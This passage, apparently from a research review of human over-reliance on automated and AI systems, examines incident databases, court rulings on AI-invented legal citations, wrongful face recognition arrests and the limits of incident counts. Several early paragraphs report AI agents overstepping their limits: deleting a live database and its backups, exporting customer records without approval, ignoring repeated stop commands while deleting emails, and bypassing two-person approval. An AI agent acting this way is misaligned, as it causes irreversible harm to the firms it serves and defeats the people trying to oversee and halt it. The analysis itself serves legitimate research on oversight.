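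The two levels of autonomy differ most in how much time people had to intervene. The few low-autonomy cases involved outputs that reached the public as soon as the system produced them. For example, Apple's AI wrongly reported that a player had won a darts championship in its summary of BBC alerts about the semi-final, before the final had been played.

Agents that act more autonomously can finish a harmful sequence of actions before a person can react. A coding agent from Cursor was working on a routine task for PocketOS when it deleted the firm's live database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. The access key it used was meant for managing web domains but also permitted deletion. At a financial services firm, a request worded like routine administration led an agent to export 45,000 customer records. The firm's system required no one to approve the export and recorded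 it only after the data had left.

The deletion took nine seconds, so even a vigilant employee could hardly have stopped it, and the incident does not show that anyone was watching too little. If anyone over-relied on the agent, they did so earlier, when they let it work with access to live data. Even that is uncertain, because they may not have known what the key allowed. Parasuraman and Riley's category of "abuse", which covers failures by designers and managers, may fit better. An investigator would need to know who granted the access and what they had been told.

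Attentive supervision can also fail when the person has more than nine seconds. A director working on AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting emails from her inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but the commands had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues classify the case separately, as a failed intervention, though a short summary might make it sound like careless delegation.

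A formal requirement for human oversight may not help if an agent can bypass it. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned a bug to the company's Kiro agent, which inherited the engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but this access let the agent skip that step. It deleted and recreated part of the system, taking a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

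Dependency on systems with low autonomy mostly formed around conversation, as people turned to a chatbot for support they might otherwise have sought from family or friends. In one case, a 14-year-old boy became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion over ten months and died by suicide. His family's lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had fuelled the attachment. These relationships develop over months, and a coder cannot usually point to one wrong output that the person should have rejected.

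In high-autonomy cases, Wang and colleagues describe people who gradually stop supervising because the system keeps working. Their main example is the driver who died at Williston in 2016, whose use of Autopilot they call a habit built over months. Their evidence comes partly from news coverage of videos in which he praised the system. The NTSB's log covered only his final trip, so it could not show how his attention had changed since he began using Autopilot. The explanation is plausible and resembles automation complacency, but it has little support because the collection includes only five high-autonomy dependency cases.

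Wang and colleagues do not use their counts to estimate how common each failure is in practice. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists cover. Their "high autonomy" category also combines users who approve a plan before the agent starts with users who see only a summary afterwards, although only those who approve a plan have a chance to prevent harm.

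The result about time to intervene is still persuasive because the mechanism is easy to see in the individual cases. As agents complete more work between checks, a person has fewer outputs to accept or reject, and more depends on the initial decision to delegate. Incident records contain little information about that decision. Wang and colleagues found that neither database records how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve them, or whether the result could be undone. With those details, a researcher could begin to distinguish an employee who approved a deletion without reading the request from one who never received a request.

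## Court rulings and official inquiries

Court rulings on invented legal citations usually show whether anyone was supposed to check a system's output, a detail that news stories often leave out. When a lawyer's brief cites a case that a language model made up, the error is easy to prove. A cited rule "either exists or it doesn't", according to a director of the software company Avvoka quoted in Law Gazette (2026). A named person has signed the brief and is responsible for its accuracy, so a judge can demand an explanation and rule on it.

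The best-known ruling, Mata v. Avianca, concerns the brief Ibrahim and colleagues mention, which cited six invented cases. Lawyers for a client suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research. They later said their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the client's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

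On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they made false statements after the fake citations in their brief came to light. The ruling is good evidence of over-reliance in the original brief, but the judge was also punishing the lawyers' later conduct. If they believed the copies of the cases were real, they had checked ChatGPT's output against more of its own output, as the Royal Majesty's officers did with their GPS.

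### What the databases count

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected such rulings from around the world since 2023. Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court "explicitly found (or implied)" that someone relied on false material from generative AI, usually a fake citation. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though Charlotin uses judgement to make some exceptions. The database held 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a paper from the same month, gives a total of 2,203.

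An entry does not always mean that a court punished someone or found the error itself. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court had not established whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin found at least two instances using his own citation checker. In a California case that month, a lawyer cited a nonexistent criminal case because Bloomberg Law, an established research service, had reported it. The court called the mistake inadvertent and imposed no sanctions. Lawyers normally rely on such services, so a researcher would have to decide whether this lawyer should have checked further.

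Most entries involve people without a lawyer. Of the 1,492 US decisions in the October count, Vaquill found that 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) concerned lawyers. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a study by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, separately searched official court records in ten countries and territories for cases up to September 2025 in which someone had used AI or appeared to have used it. Of the 520 cases it found, 351 involved self-represented people and 139 involved lawyers.

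Self-represented litigants who file invented cases have accepted a wrong output, as lawyers who file them have, but they may have had less chance of catching the error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can fabricate cases. Free websites publish many court decisions, so they could have done some checking if they had known to. Lawyers are trained and obliged to check, so their cases are stronger evidence of over-reliance.

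Totals also depend on how the cases are collected. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three US counts from early June 2026, one each from Charlotin, Lexis and Westlaw. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial research services, put a warning on any decision that discusses citations they cannot verify.

| Source | Federal decisions | State and territorial decisions | Total |
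|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three sources nearly agree on federal courts, but Charlotin's database has more than twice as many state decisions as Westlaw. Much of the difference in the totals therefore seems to come from how well each covers state courts. Definitions also affect the counts. The Sydney researchers had counted 87 Australian cases by September 2025, while Charlotin's database held only 74 in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The Sydney collection includes any use of AI that a court mentioned, even if it produced nothing false.

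The librarian who wrote the UNC comparison found it "somewhat chilling" that all three sources contain only cases in which someone was caught and a court reported it. Castel had attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to the Mata ruling as an example, and the commercial services Lexis and Westlaw both imported its text and added links to the citations inside it. They removed the text within a few days.

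### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's database to study 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the court orders, identified the firms responsible and looked up how many lawyers each had. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were lawyers practising alone (65) or firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (51). Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

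Small firms may check less carefully, since a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read a draft and often no librarian or cheap access to a research service. The 90% figure does not establish this, because Pfefferkorn does not compare it with the share of court filings that small firms produce. She describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and if they also produced 90% of filings, their share of these cases would be no higher than expected.

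The result could also depend on which errors were detected. The lawyers who filed false citations represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Some of those plaintiffs were presumably suing companies or insurers whose lawyers had the time and money to look up every citation. An equally careless brief in a dispute between two small firms might go unchallenged. The database does not record how each error was found, so Pfefferkorn's figures cannot show whether some groups of lawyers appear more often because they were more careless or because their filings were checked more closely.

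Her list of repeat cases is more informative. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticized one of them four times in 30 days. That lawyer may have filed the later briefs before the first warning. But a lawyer who cites another invented case after a judge has objected to the first can no longer claim not to know that AI makes cases up.

### More errors, more use or more detection

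The number of rulings has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of December 2025, about 90% written that year. Demir reports that 1,264 of the 2,203 decisions date from 2026. The database has 4 entries for US lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October.

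None of this shows lawyers have become more careless. If twice as many of them use AI and each checks its output as often as before, the number of false citations will roughly double. Better software could offset this by inventing fewer cases, but the research Demir cites gives little sign of that. In one study, the rate of false citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.1. In another, research tools built for lawyers gave false information for 17% to 33% of queries.

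Courts have also become better at finding these errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a California appeal in which the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court raised them. A Texas federal court has since urged lawyers to flag such errors in each other's briefs. Lawyers and judges can now use automated citation checkers, and the Sydney researchers point out that new court guidance on AI may lead judges to mention AI in rulings where they would once have ignored it. Each of these changes would raise the count even if the number of false citations stayed the same.

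More recently, the trend seems to have reversed. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, or judges may be writing fewer rulings about a problem that has become routine. Part of the fall may also disappear as more decisions are added to the database. Demir's figures imply 939 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Most of these additional decisions must have been added months after the courts issued them, so the latest quarter is likely to be the least complete.

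The errors may also be changing. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A search engine will show in seconds that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the claim. In Demir's experiment, six inexpensive language models had to choose from a list what a cited case had decided. When Demir removed the right answer but left "none of these" as an option, they still picked a wrong answer between 38% and 86% of the time. If lawyers learn to confirm only that a case exists, the number of invented citations could fall while these less visible errors continue.

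Judges sometimes make these errors too. In October 2026 a federal appeals court took a Mississippi case away from a judge whose order had cited a non-existent decision and quoted made-up legislative text (Dechert, *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage*, 2026). A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge said the draft should never have been issued. In most cases an opposing lawyer or a judge has a chance to catch a false citation before a decision relies on it, but here the false material was already in a court order.

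### The reasons lawyers give

Court files often contain the user's own account of why they did not check, which medical device reports lack. In the first wave of cases, lawyers repeatedly told judges that they did not know AI could invent information, or that they had taken the tool for a legal database like Westlaw, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). This kind of over-reliance comes from a mistaken belief about what the system does, and it can happen without inattention or a bias towards machines.

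Later explanations are more varied. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of US cases. The lawyers cited illness, bereavement, computer faults and short deadlines, but most often blamed their assistants. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief had asked a paralegal to draft it and did not have time to review the draft carefully. A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation phone said he had not known that his law clerk used AI.

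If these accounts are true, the person who signed a brief may not be the person who over-relied on the software. The Texas lawyer relied too much on his clerk, and could have made the same mistake if the clerk had copied the cases from a bad textbook. A study that recorded only who signed the filing would count this as a lawyer trusting AI. The accounts may also be false. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer whom a court suspended. He had found the fake cases before a hearing, said nothing to the court, and then wrongly blamed an intern.

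The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession summarises Australian cases, including a few with more revealing explanations. In a 2025 immigration case, a lawyer first claimed to have done conventional research, but later admitted using the chatbot Claude to find authorities. He had validated the result with a second AI system, Microsoft Copilot, instead of a legal database, and said that he had "developed an overconfidence in relying on AI Tools". In another case, a junior solicitor working remotely compiled citations with Google Scholar and did not verify them, and the judge blamed inexperience and poor supervision.

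A Louisiana case from 2026 provides the best evidence of over-reliance on the AI itself. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft and told him. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it, and the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. The Straits Times reports that, according to the court's order, the lawyer had believed the output was accurate. He must have known of the problem, since he had just seen the same system make the same kind of error.

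In *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Legg, McNamara and Alimardani attribute such behaviour partly to automation bias and partly to what they call verification drift. An article in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, describes this drift among students who had been trained to use AI responsibly but still failed to check its work. They began cautiously, but checking came to seem less necessary because the text was fluent and much of it was accurate. This resembles the automation complacency that a pilot may develop over years, but a student may develop it over a single assignment. The article offers drift only as a possible explanation.

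Ignorance and drift call for different remedies. A warning should help someone who does not know that AI invents cases, but the students had already been warned. Rulings increased after the American Bar Association issued its guidance in July 2024, but AI use was growing over the same period, so the increase is not clear evidence of drift. To compare the explanations properly, researchers would need to classify the reasons given in hundreds of rulings, separate what lawyers claimed from what judges accepted, and record who had used the AI.

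The existing studies do not go that far. The Sydney researchers sorted their cases by type of user and described recurring problems, but they summarised the lawyers' reasons one case at a time. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases and coded what lawyers did after the error was discovered. Those who promptly admitted it faced serious consequences much less often. That gives lawyers a good reason to confess, and perhaps also to present the mistake as innocent. The judges, like the Florida jury in the Autopilot case, were deciding who was responsible rather than why the error happened.

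### Arrests after face recognition matches

Police use face recognition software to identify people in security videos. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a software match, and Hoffmann's study discusses at least eleven incidents. These are minimum figures, because a suspect may never learn that software produced their name, and prosecutors can drop a weak case without publicity.

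Usually, an officer submits a still from the video, and the software compares it with a collection of police or driving licence photographs. The software returns a list of similar faces, and an analyst chooses a candidate from it. A detective then places the candidate's photograph among several others and asks a witness to pick out the culprit. If the witness chooses the candidate, the detective can apply for an arrest warrant. Police policies often describe the match as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence.

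Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 shows how weak that confirmation can be. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and a search using a blurred image from the shop's camera returned an old licence photograph of Williams. Detectives showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft. She picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours.

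Facial recognition software selects people because they resemble the person in the video, so an innocent candidate will tend to look more like the culprit than the others in a photo line-up. A witness who chooses that candidate may only be noticing the same resemblance, rather than providing an independent check. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up.

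Some of the evidence against a match was easy to see. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 although he had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video did not. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The Post concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the eight people through basic work, such as checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up DNA and fingerprints.

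These cases meet the definition of over-reliance because officers acted on a wrong match that they could have checked. It is less certain that automation bias explains them. An officer who ignored visible tattoos gave the match, or the witness, more weight than the evidence in front of him, but an officer who never asked for an alibi had no contrary evidence to weigh. Detectives also fixed on the wrong suspect long before they had this software, often because a witness had identified the wrong person, and in several of these cases they had both a match and a witness. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to compare how thoroughly detectives checked suspects named by software with how thoroughly they checked other suspects.

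### The English tests

Hoffmann treats a British visa scandal as a failure of human oversight, a view that can be checked against an official audit. In February 2014 the BBC broadcast secret footage of impostors sitting English tests for people who needed to pass them to stay in the UK. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, asked ETS, the American company that supplied the test, to look for other cases. ETS used voice recognition software to find recordings in which the same voice appeared under different names. Two listeners had to agree on a match before ETS declared a test invalid.

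The National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending, published its investigation in 2019. Of 58,459 tests taken in the UK between 2011 and 2014, ETS had classed 58% as invalid and 39% as questionable, so it regarded 97% as suspicious. The 97% may include tests that the software did not flag, because a test could be questionable without any voice match, for instance if it took place at a centre where many other results were invalid. The figures therefore do not show what share of the software's matches listeners confirmed.

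Neither percentage is enough to show automation bias. That would require knowing how many of the software's matches the listeners rejected and how often they accepted a wrong one. A high rate of agreement would not be enough either, because two careful listeners would often agree with the software if it was usually right. It may have been, since organised cheating did happen and courts convicted people for arranging it.

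Factors other than reliance on the software could explain any mistakes the listeners made. They had tens of thousands of recordings to judge, and an expert witness in one set of appeals criticised how little was known about their training. Listeners with little training who have to decide quickly whether two unfamiliar voices sound alike may accept a false match simply because the task is hard. A listener told to look for clear reasons to reject a match would also probably accept more matches than one told to start from scratch. An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same recordings to listeners who did not know the software's conclusion.

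A speech expert whom the Home Office engaged in 2016 estimated that the whole process produced false matches less than 1% of the time. With about 34,000 invalid results, even 1% would mean about 340 wrong accusations. According to the audit, people had won about 3,600 of 12,500 appeals. This 29% success rate does not measure how often the accusations were wrong, because judges could allow an appeal on other grounds, such as human rights, and people who had left the country may never have appealed.

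The evidence of over-reliance is stronger for the Home Office than for the listeners. The Home Office began cancelling people's permission to stay based on ETS's results, although the auditors found that it lacked the expertise to validate them and had not sought an expert opinion at that stage. For officials deciding a student's case, "invalid" was a finished verdict from a contractor, and it probably looked safer to accept because two people had confirmed it. The officials could have asked how often the listeners disagreed with the software before acting on the verdict.

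## What incident counts can and cannot show

Like the figures on the English tests, most incident counts give researchers only part of the information they need. They include the failures that somebody noticed and reported, but not the occasions when people used the same system without harm.

### What a count is made of

A count of reported incidents is the product of three numbers:

reported incidents = uses × chance of harm per use × chance that a harm is reported

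Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts mix these three together. Their remedy, borrowed from epidemiology, is to estimate exposure and harm separately before drawing conclusions about risk.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
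| Harms | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
| Chance that a harm is reported | 10% | 20% | 2 times |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 100 | 10 times |

Reported incidents can rise tenfold even when each use has become half as risky. If total harms still rise fivefold, the system is safer only for someone deciding whether to use it once. A regulator planning how to help the victims would have good reason to worry.

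An incident count can track risk if the number of uses is known and the chance of reporting stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable reporting bias cancels out when researchers compare two periods. But reporting often changes, as it did when courts began looking for invented citations. It also differs between companies. Tesla learns of many crashes over the mobile network, while most of its rivals wait for customers to file claims.

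### Two attempts to turn counts into rates

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method by asking how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people in the United States sought support. A language model found two matching incidents from 2024 and 12 from 2025 in the AI Incident Database.

One estimate of exposure starts from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this percentage to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's test results suggested that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, and about 8% by the end of that year. The estimated number of undesirable responses therefore rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025,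 while their share of the relevant conversations fell from 60% to about a third.

The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's own figures, which the researchers applied to every other company. They used the same 0.15% for both years, so the growth in exposure comes entirely from user growth. When they allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% probability that use was rising while risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that risk per conversation was rising. In the remaining 32%, the trend was unclear. This weakly supports the claim that chatbots became safer, but the raw counts would have suggested the opposite, with no indication of the uncertainty.

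Better data exist for self-driving cars in California. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and must also report the total distance driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

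The two series were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. Part of the mismatch arose because the database series included Teslas supervised by their drivers and some incidents outside California. Even so, the monthly news count was a very poor guide to collisions.

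Abraham and colleagues used the mileage figures to calculate the number of incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, this rate fell while the number of incidents stayed nearly flat. They suggest that growth in driving, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data do not establish that the cars became safer.

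### A share of incidents is not a risk

Ibrahim and colleagues found over-reliance in 11% of recorded incidents. This figure doesn't show how often over-reliance leads to harm, which a hospital manager would more likely want to know. To work that out, a researcher would also need to know how often people over-rely on a system and nothing bad happens.

Suppose a database contains 1,000 incidents, and in 110 of them, or 11%, someone used an output without adequate checks. That share is consistent with very different levels of risk, depending on how often people skip those checks. If they skip them in only 1% of all uses, an unchecked use is about 12 times as likely as a checked one to end in a recorded incident. If they skip them in 11% of uses, checked and unchecked uses are equally likely to end in one. If they skip them in half of all uses, unchecked uses appear about eight times safer,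 perhaps because people save their checking for difficult cases.

Uneven reporting could also explain the whole difference in harm between use problems and device problems in the medical device reports that Lyell and colleagues studied. If people reported every harmful event and every device fault, but only about one in eight harmless use problems, the true number of use problems would be about 75 rather than 18, and the difference in harm would disappear. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of calculation to set limits on how far unreported incidents could change a result.

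### The errors that people caught

The same paper separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm. When human oversight stops a failure from causing harm, there is usually no incident to report.

Incident reports alone cannot show what share of a system's errors people catch. Suppose two clinics use diagnostic software. At one, the software gives 1,000 wrong results in a year, and the staff catch 990. At the other, it gives 20, and the staff catch 10. Each clinic has ten harmful incidents, and oversight failed in all of them, even though the first team caught 99% of the errors and the second caught half.

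*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, rules out using its counts to judge how well controls work, because people seldom report controls that worked. Wang and colleagues likewise note that the public record rarely includes failures that an organisation caught internally or that nobody noticed. The record therefore leaves out most cases where oversight succeeded, as well as most unnoticed errors, which may be the most complete form of over-reliance.

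*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests measuring failures directly, either by testing a system whose error rate is known or by logging failures that someone stopped in time. A log would give the clinics' managers the missing 990 cases if staff filled it in. But a nurse who corrects a wrong dose in a few seconds may not think the error worth recording, so a log can also make oversight look less effective than it is.

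### Estimating what is missing

The overlap between two databases can be used to estimate the total number of incidents. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in another. Wang and colleagues counted 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in the AIAAIC repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Six appeared in both, so the two databases held 30 different incidents.

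The AIAAIC repository contained six of the AI Incident Database's 16 incidents, or 37.5%. If its 20 incidents were also 37.5% of all such incidents, the total would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53. About 23 of those would be missing from both databases.

This calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. But both databases depend on the news, so a widely reported incident tends to appear in both and an unreported one in neither, which makes the estimate too low. If 200 incidents had happened and journalists had covered 53, the estimate could still be about 53, because the other 147 had no chance of appearing in either database.

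Other problems could make the estimate too high. If the databases gave the same event different titles and only one title contained the word "agent", the overlap would look too small. The numbers are also so small that a slight change in the overlap changes the total a lot. An overlap of eight would have given a total of 40, and an overlap of four would have given 80. The estimate is a reasonable sign that many incidents are missing, but it is too rough to use to correct a count.

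In their wider search, Wang and colleagues found only 29 duplicates among 979 records. If the overlap had been the same as in the "agent" sample, there would have been about 163. The sample may have been unusual, or the researchers, who compared titles and descriptions, may have missed some duplicates. If they did miss some, their collection counts some incidents twice while omitting others.

Searches can also miss incidents that are already in a database. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in their study. At that rate, they missed about 228 incidents in all, with a plausible range of roughly 140 to 320. Their final collection of 695 would be about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases. This estimate does not account for incidents that never reached the news.

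### What journalists cover and companies disclose

Hoffmann explains that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that attract attention or fit a current public debate. Deliberate misuse of generative AI has had plenty of coverage. Less dramatic harms, such as those caused by using a working system in an unsuitable setting, are probably under-represented.

Reporting bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reported incidents, while familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting is probably much the stronger effect. This is plausible for over-reliance, since news outlets are less likely to cover lawyers filing invented citations once many such cases have been reported.

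US-listed companies have to tell investors about important events, so their filings might be a useful supplement to the news. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how many known incidents appear in those filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the 12 months after an incident.

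Only seven of the 307 incidents (2.3%) appeared in the filings. Companies described four of them specifically and disclosed only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, for the other three. For another 278 incidents, the filings mentioned a similar technology or harm in general terms, but they mentioned both for only 84 of these. The researchers found nothing related for the remaining 22.

As a check, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents they had classified as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases, so the total could be as low as five, which would not change the conclusion.

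The companies did not necessarily break the law. Securities law requires disclosure of information that matters to investors, and many of these incidents may have been too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. The seven incidents that companies did disclose mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported about $304 million in charges from closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business. The companies disclosed none of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors, a group that would probably include many cases of people accepting a false answer.

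Company filings are therefore a poor place to look for everyday over-reliance. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company filings, also notes that its sample leaves out companies that do not file with the US securities regulator. One of these, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### Harms without a date

Even perfect reporting would miss gradual harms, such as the damage to students' learning that Hoffmann mentions or the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that incident records probably undercount slow harms such as growing dependency. It also finds that every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from the child.

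*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes a case that editors found hard to date and count. Dutch officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not tell exactly when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. They also had to decide whether to count the case as one incident or as a separate incident for every family.

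Paeth and colleagues add that a popular system can fail many people in the same way, so one entry may represent one victim or thousands. In Mengesha and colleagues' search, the 12 matches for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries that summarised wide-ranging reports about chatbots. Counting entries gives a single death the same weight as a summary of thousands of conversations, but counting instances lets a couple of entries determine the result.

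### What incidents can prove

An incident can still prove that a failure is possible. The Royal Majesty's hourly position checks and the video of the Tempe operator are convincing evidence of how supervision can fail. The strength of such evidence depends on how well each incident was investigated rather than on the number of cases.

Like pilots' reports, a count of genuine incidents sets a minimum, but that minimum may be far too low to guide a decision. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 database matches for 2025, compared with an estimated 4 million undesirable responses.

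A collection of incidents that is far from complete can still reveal the main ways a system fails. The 23 incidents that Wang and colleagues had missed all fitted their existing 12 kinds of failure. If a thirteenth kind had made up 10% of the missed incidents, a random sample of 23 would have included at least one example about 91% of the time. For a kind that made up only 2%, the chance would be 37%, so rarer failures could easily be missed.

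Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm is only weakly related to a model's capabilities, because many incidents involve simple systems built for a single purpose. The incidents show that simple systems can do serious harm, but they cannot establish how risk varies with capability, because simple systems have been in use for longer and Hoffmann does not know how often people used each kind.

Reading incident reports closely may recover some of the context that counts lack. Abraham and colleagues used news reports to identify when the companies Waymo and Cruise expanded or stopped testing in California, which helped explain changes in the number of collisions. But they already had the state's data, so a fairer test would be to have experts who had not seen those data identify the changes from the news alone.

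### What the law requires companies to report

New reporting laws could make counts of AI incidents less dependent on news coverage, but the laws are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues described the main reporting duties as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and organisations that deploy the systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
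| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |

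In late 2026, California's duty to report incidents applies, but New York's does not yet. The EU's position is less clear because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, so those rules may not yet be producing a steady supply of reports.

The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms, and no authority has to combine or publish the reports. The California and New York laws do not require publication either. A lawyer's invented citation or Deloitte's faulty report would almost certainly fall below their thresholds.

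Mengesha and colleagues mention no requirement for these incident reports to state how many times people had used the system, or what the user saw and checked. The EU separately requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, which could produce figures on use, but the rules do not specify how to analyse the data. California is still unusual in requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report both incidents and how much the cars are driven.

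*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises New York's law for using the resources spent on training a model to decide whether it is covered. An agent built on a smaller model can still act with little supervision and use powerful tools. Developers of open models, which other people can run on their own computers, may never learn of an incident. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a system. They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and propose making reports cheaper to file. If New York adopted these changes, the number of reports would probably rise even if AI became no more dangerous.

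More reports would help research on over-reliance only if they contained the right details. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that public databases usually leave out sensitive information such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history. They want developers to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used, and to share these with investigators.

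The framework is mainly designed to explain the agent's mistakes, and its category of "cognitive errors" refers to the agent rather than the user. The logs could still provide some evidence about people. If an employee approved a long list of deletions two seconds after it appeared, a timestamped log would show that they could not have read it properly. If they took five minutes, the log would not show whether they had spent that time checking the list.

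## How to tell from a report that a person over-relied

To attribute an error to over-reliance, a reader has to establish that the system's output was wrong, that the person could have known this, and that the person would have acted differently without the output. Showing that someone accepted a wrong output is not enough, because that person may have had no way to spot the error or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. The table applies this test to five incidents.

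| Incident | Was the output wrong? | Could the person have known? | Would the person otherwise have acted differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty, second officer | Yes, by about 17 nautical miles | Yes, lookouts reported lights that did not fit the displayed position | Probably, since he would have had to use Loran-C, which was apparently showing the correct position |
| Louisiana lawyer who refiled a brief | Yes, seven quotations were false or misrepresented | Yes, his clerk had just found similar errors | Probably, since he would have had to find the quotations himself |
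| Home ECG during a heart attack | Perhaps not, but the device could not detect heart attacks | Yes, from the labelling | Yes, by the patient's own account |
| Heart scan software | Yes, judging by a second analysis | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| PocketOS database | Yes, the agent deleted live data | Not during the nine seconds it took | Nobody had time to act |

The ECG case needs a slightly different test because the patient used the device for a task it could not do. A reader has to show that the device was unfit for that task, even if its output was correct.

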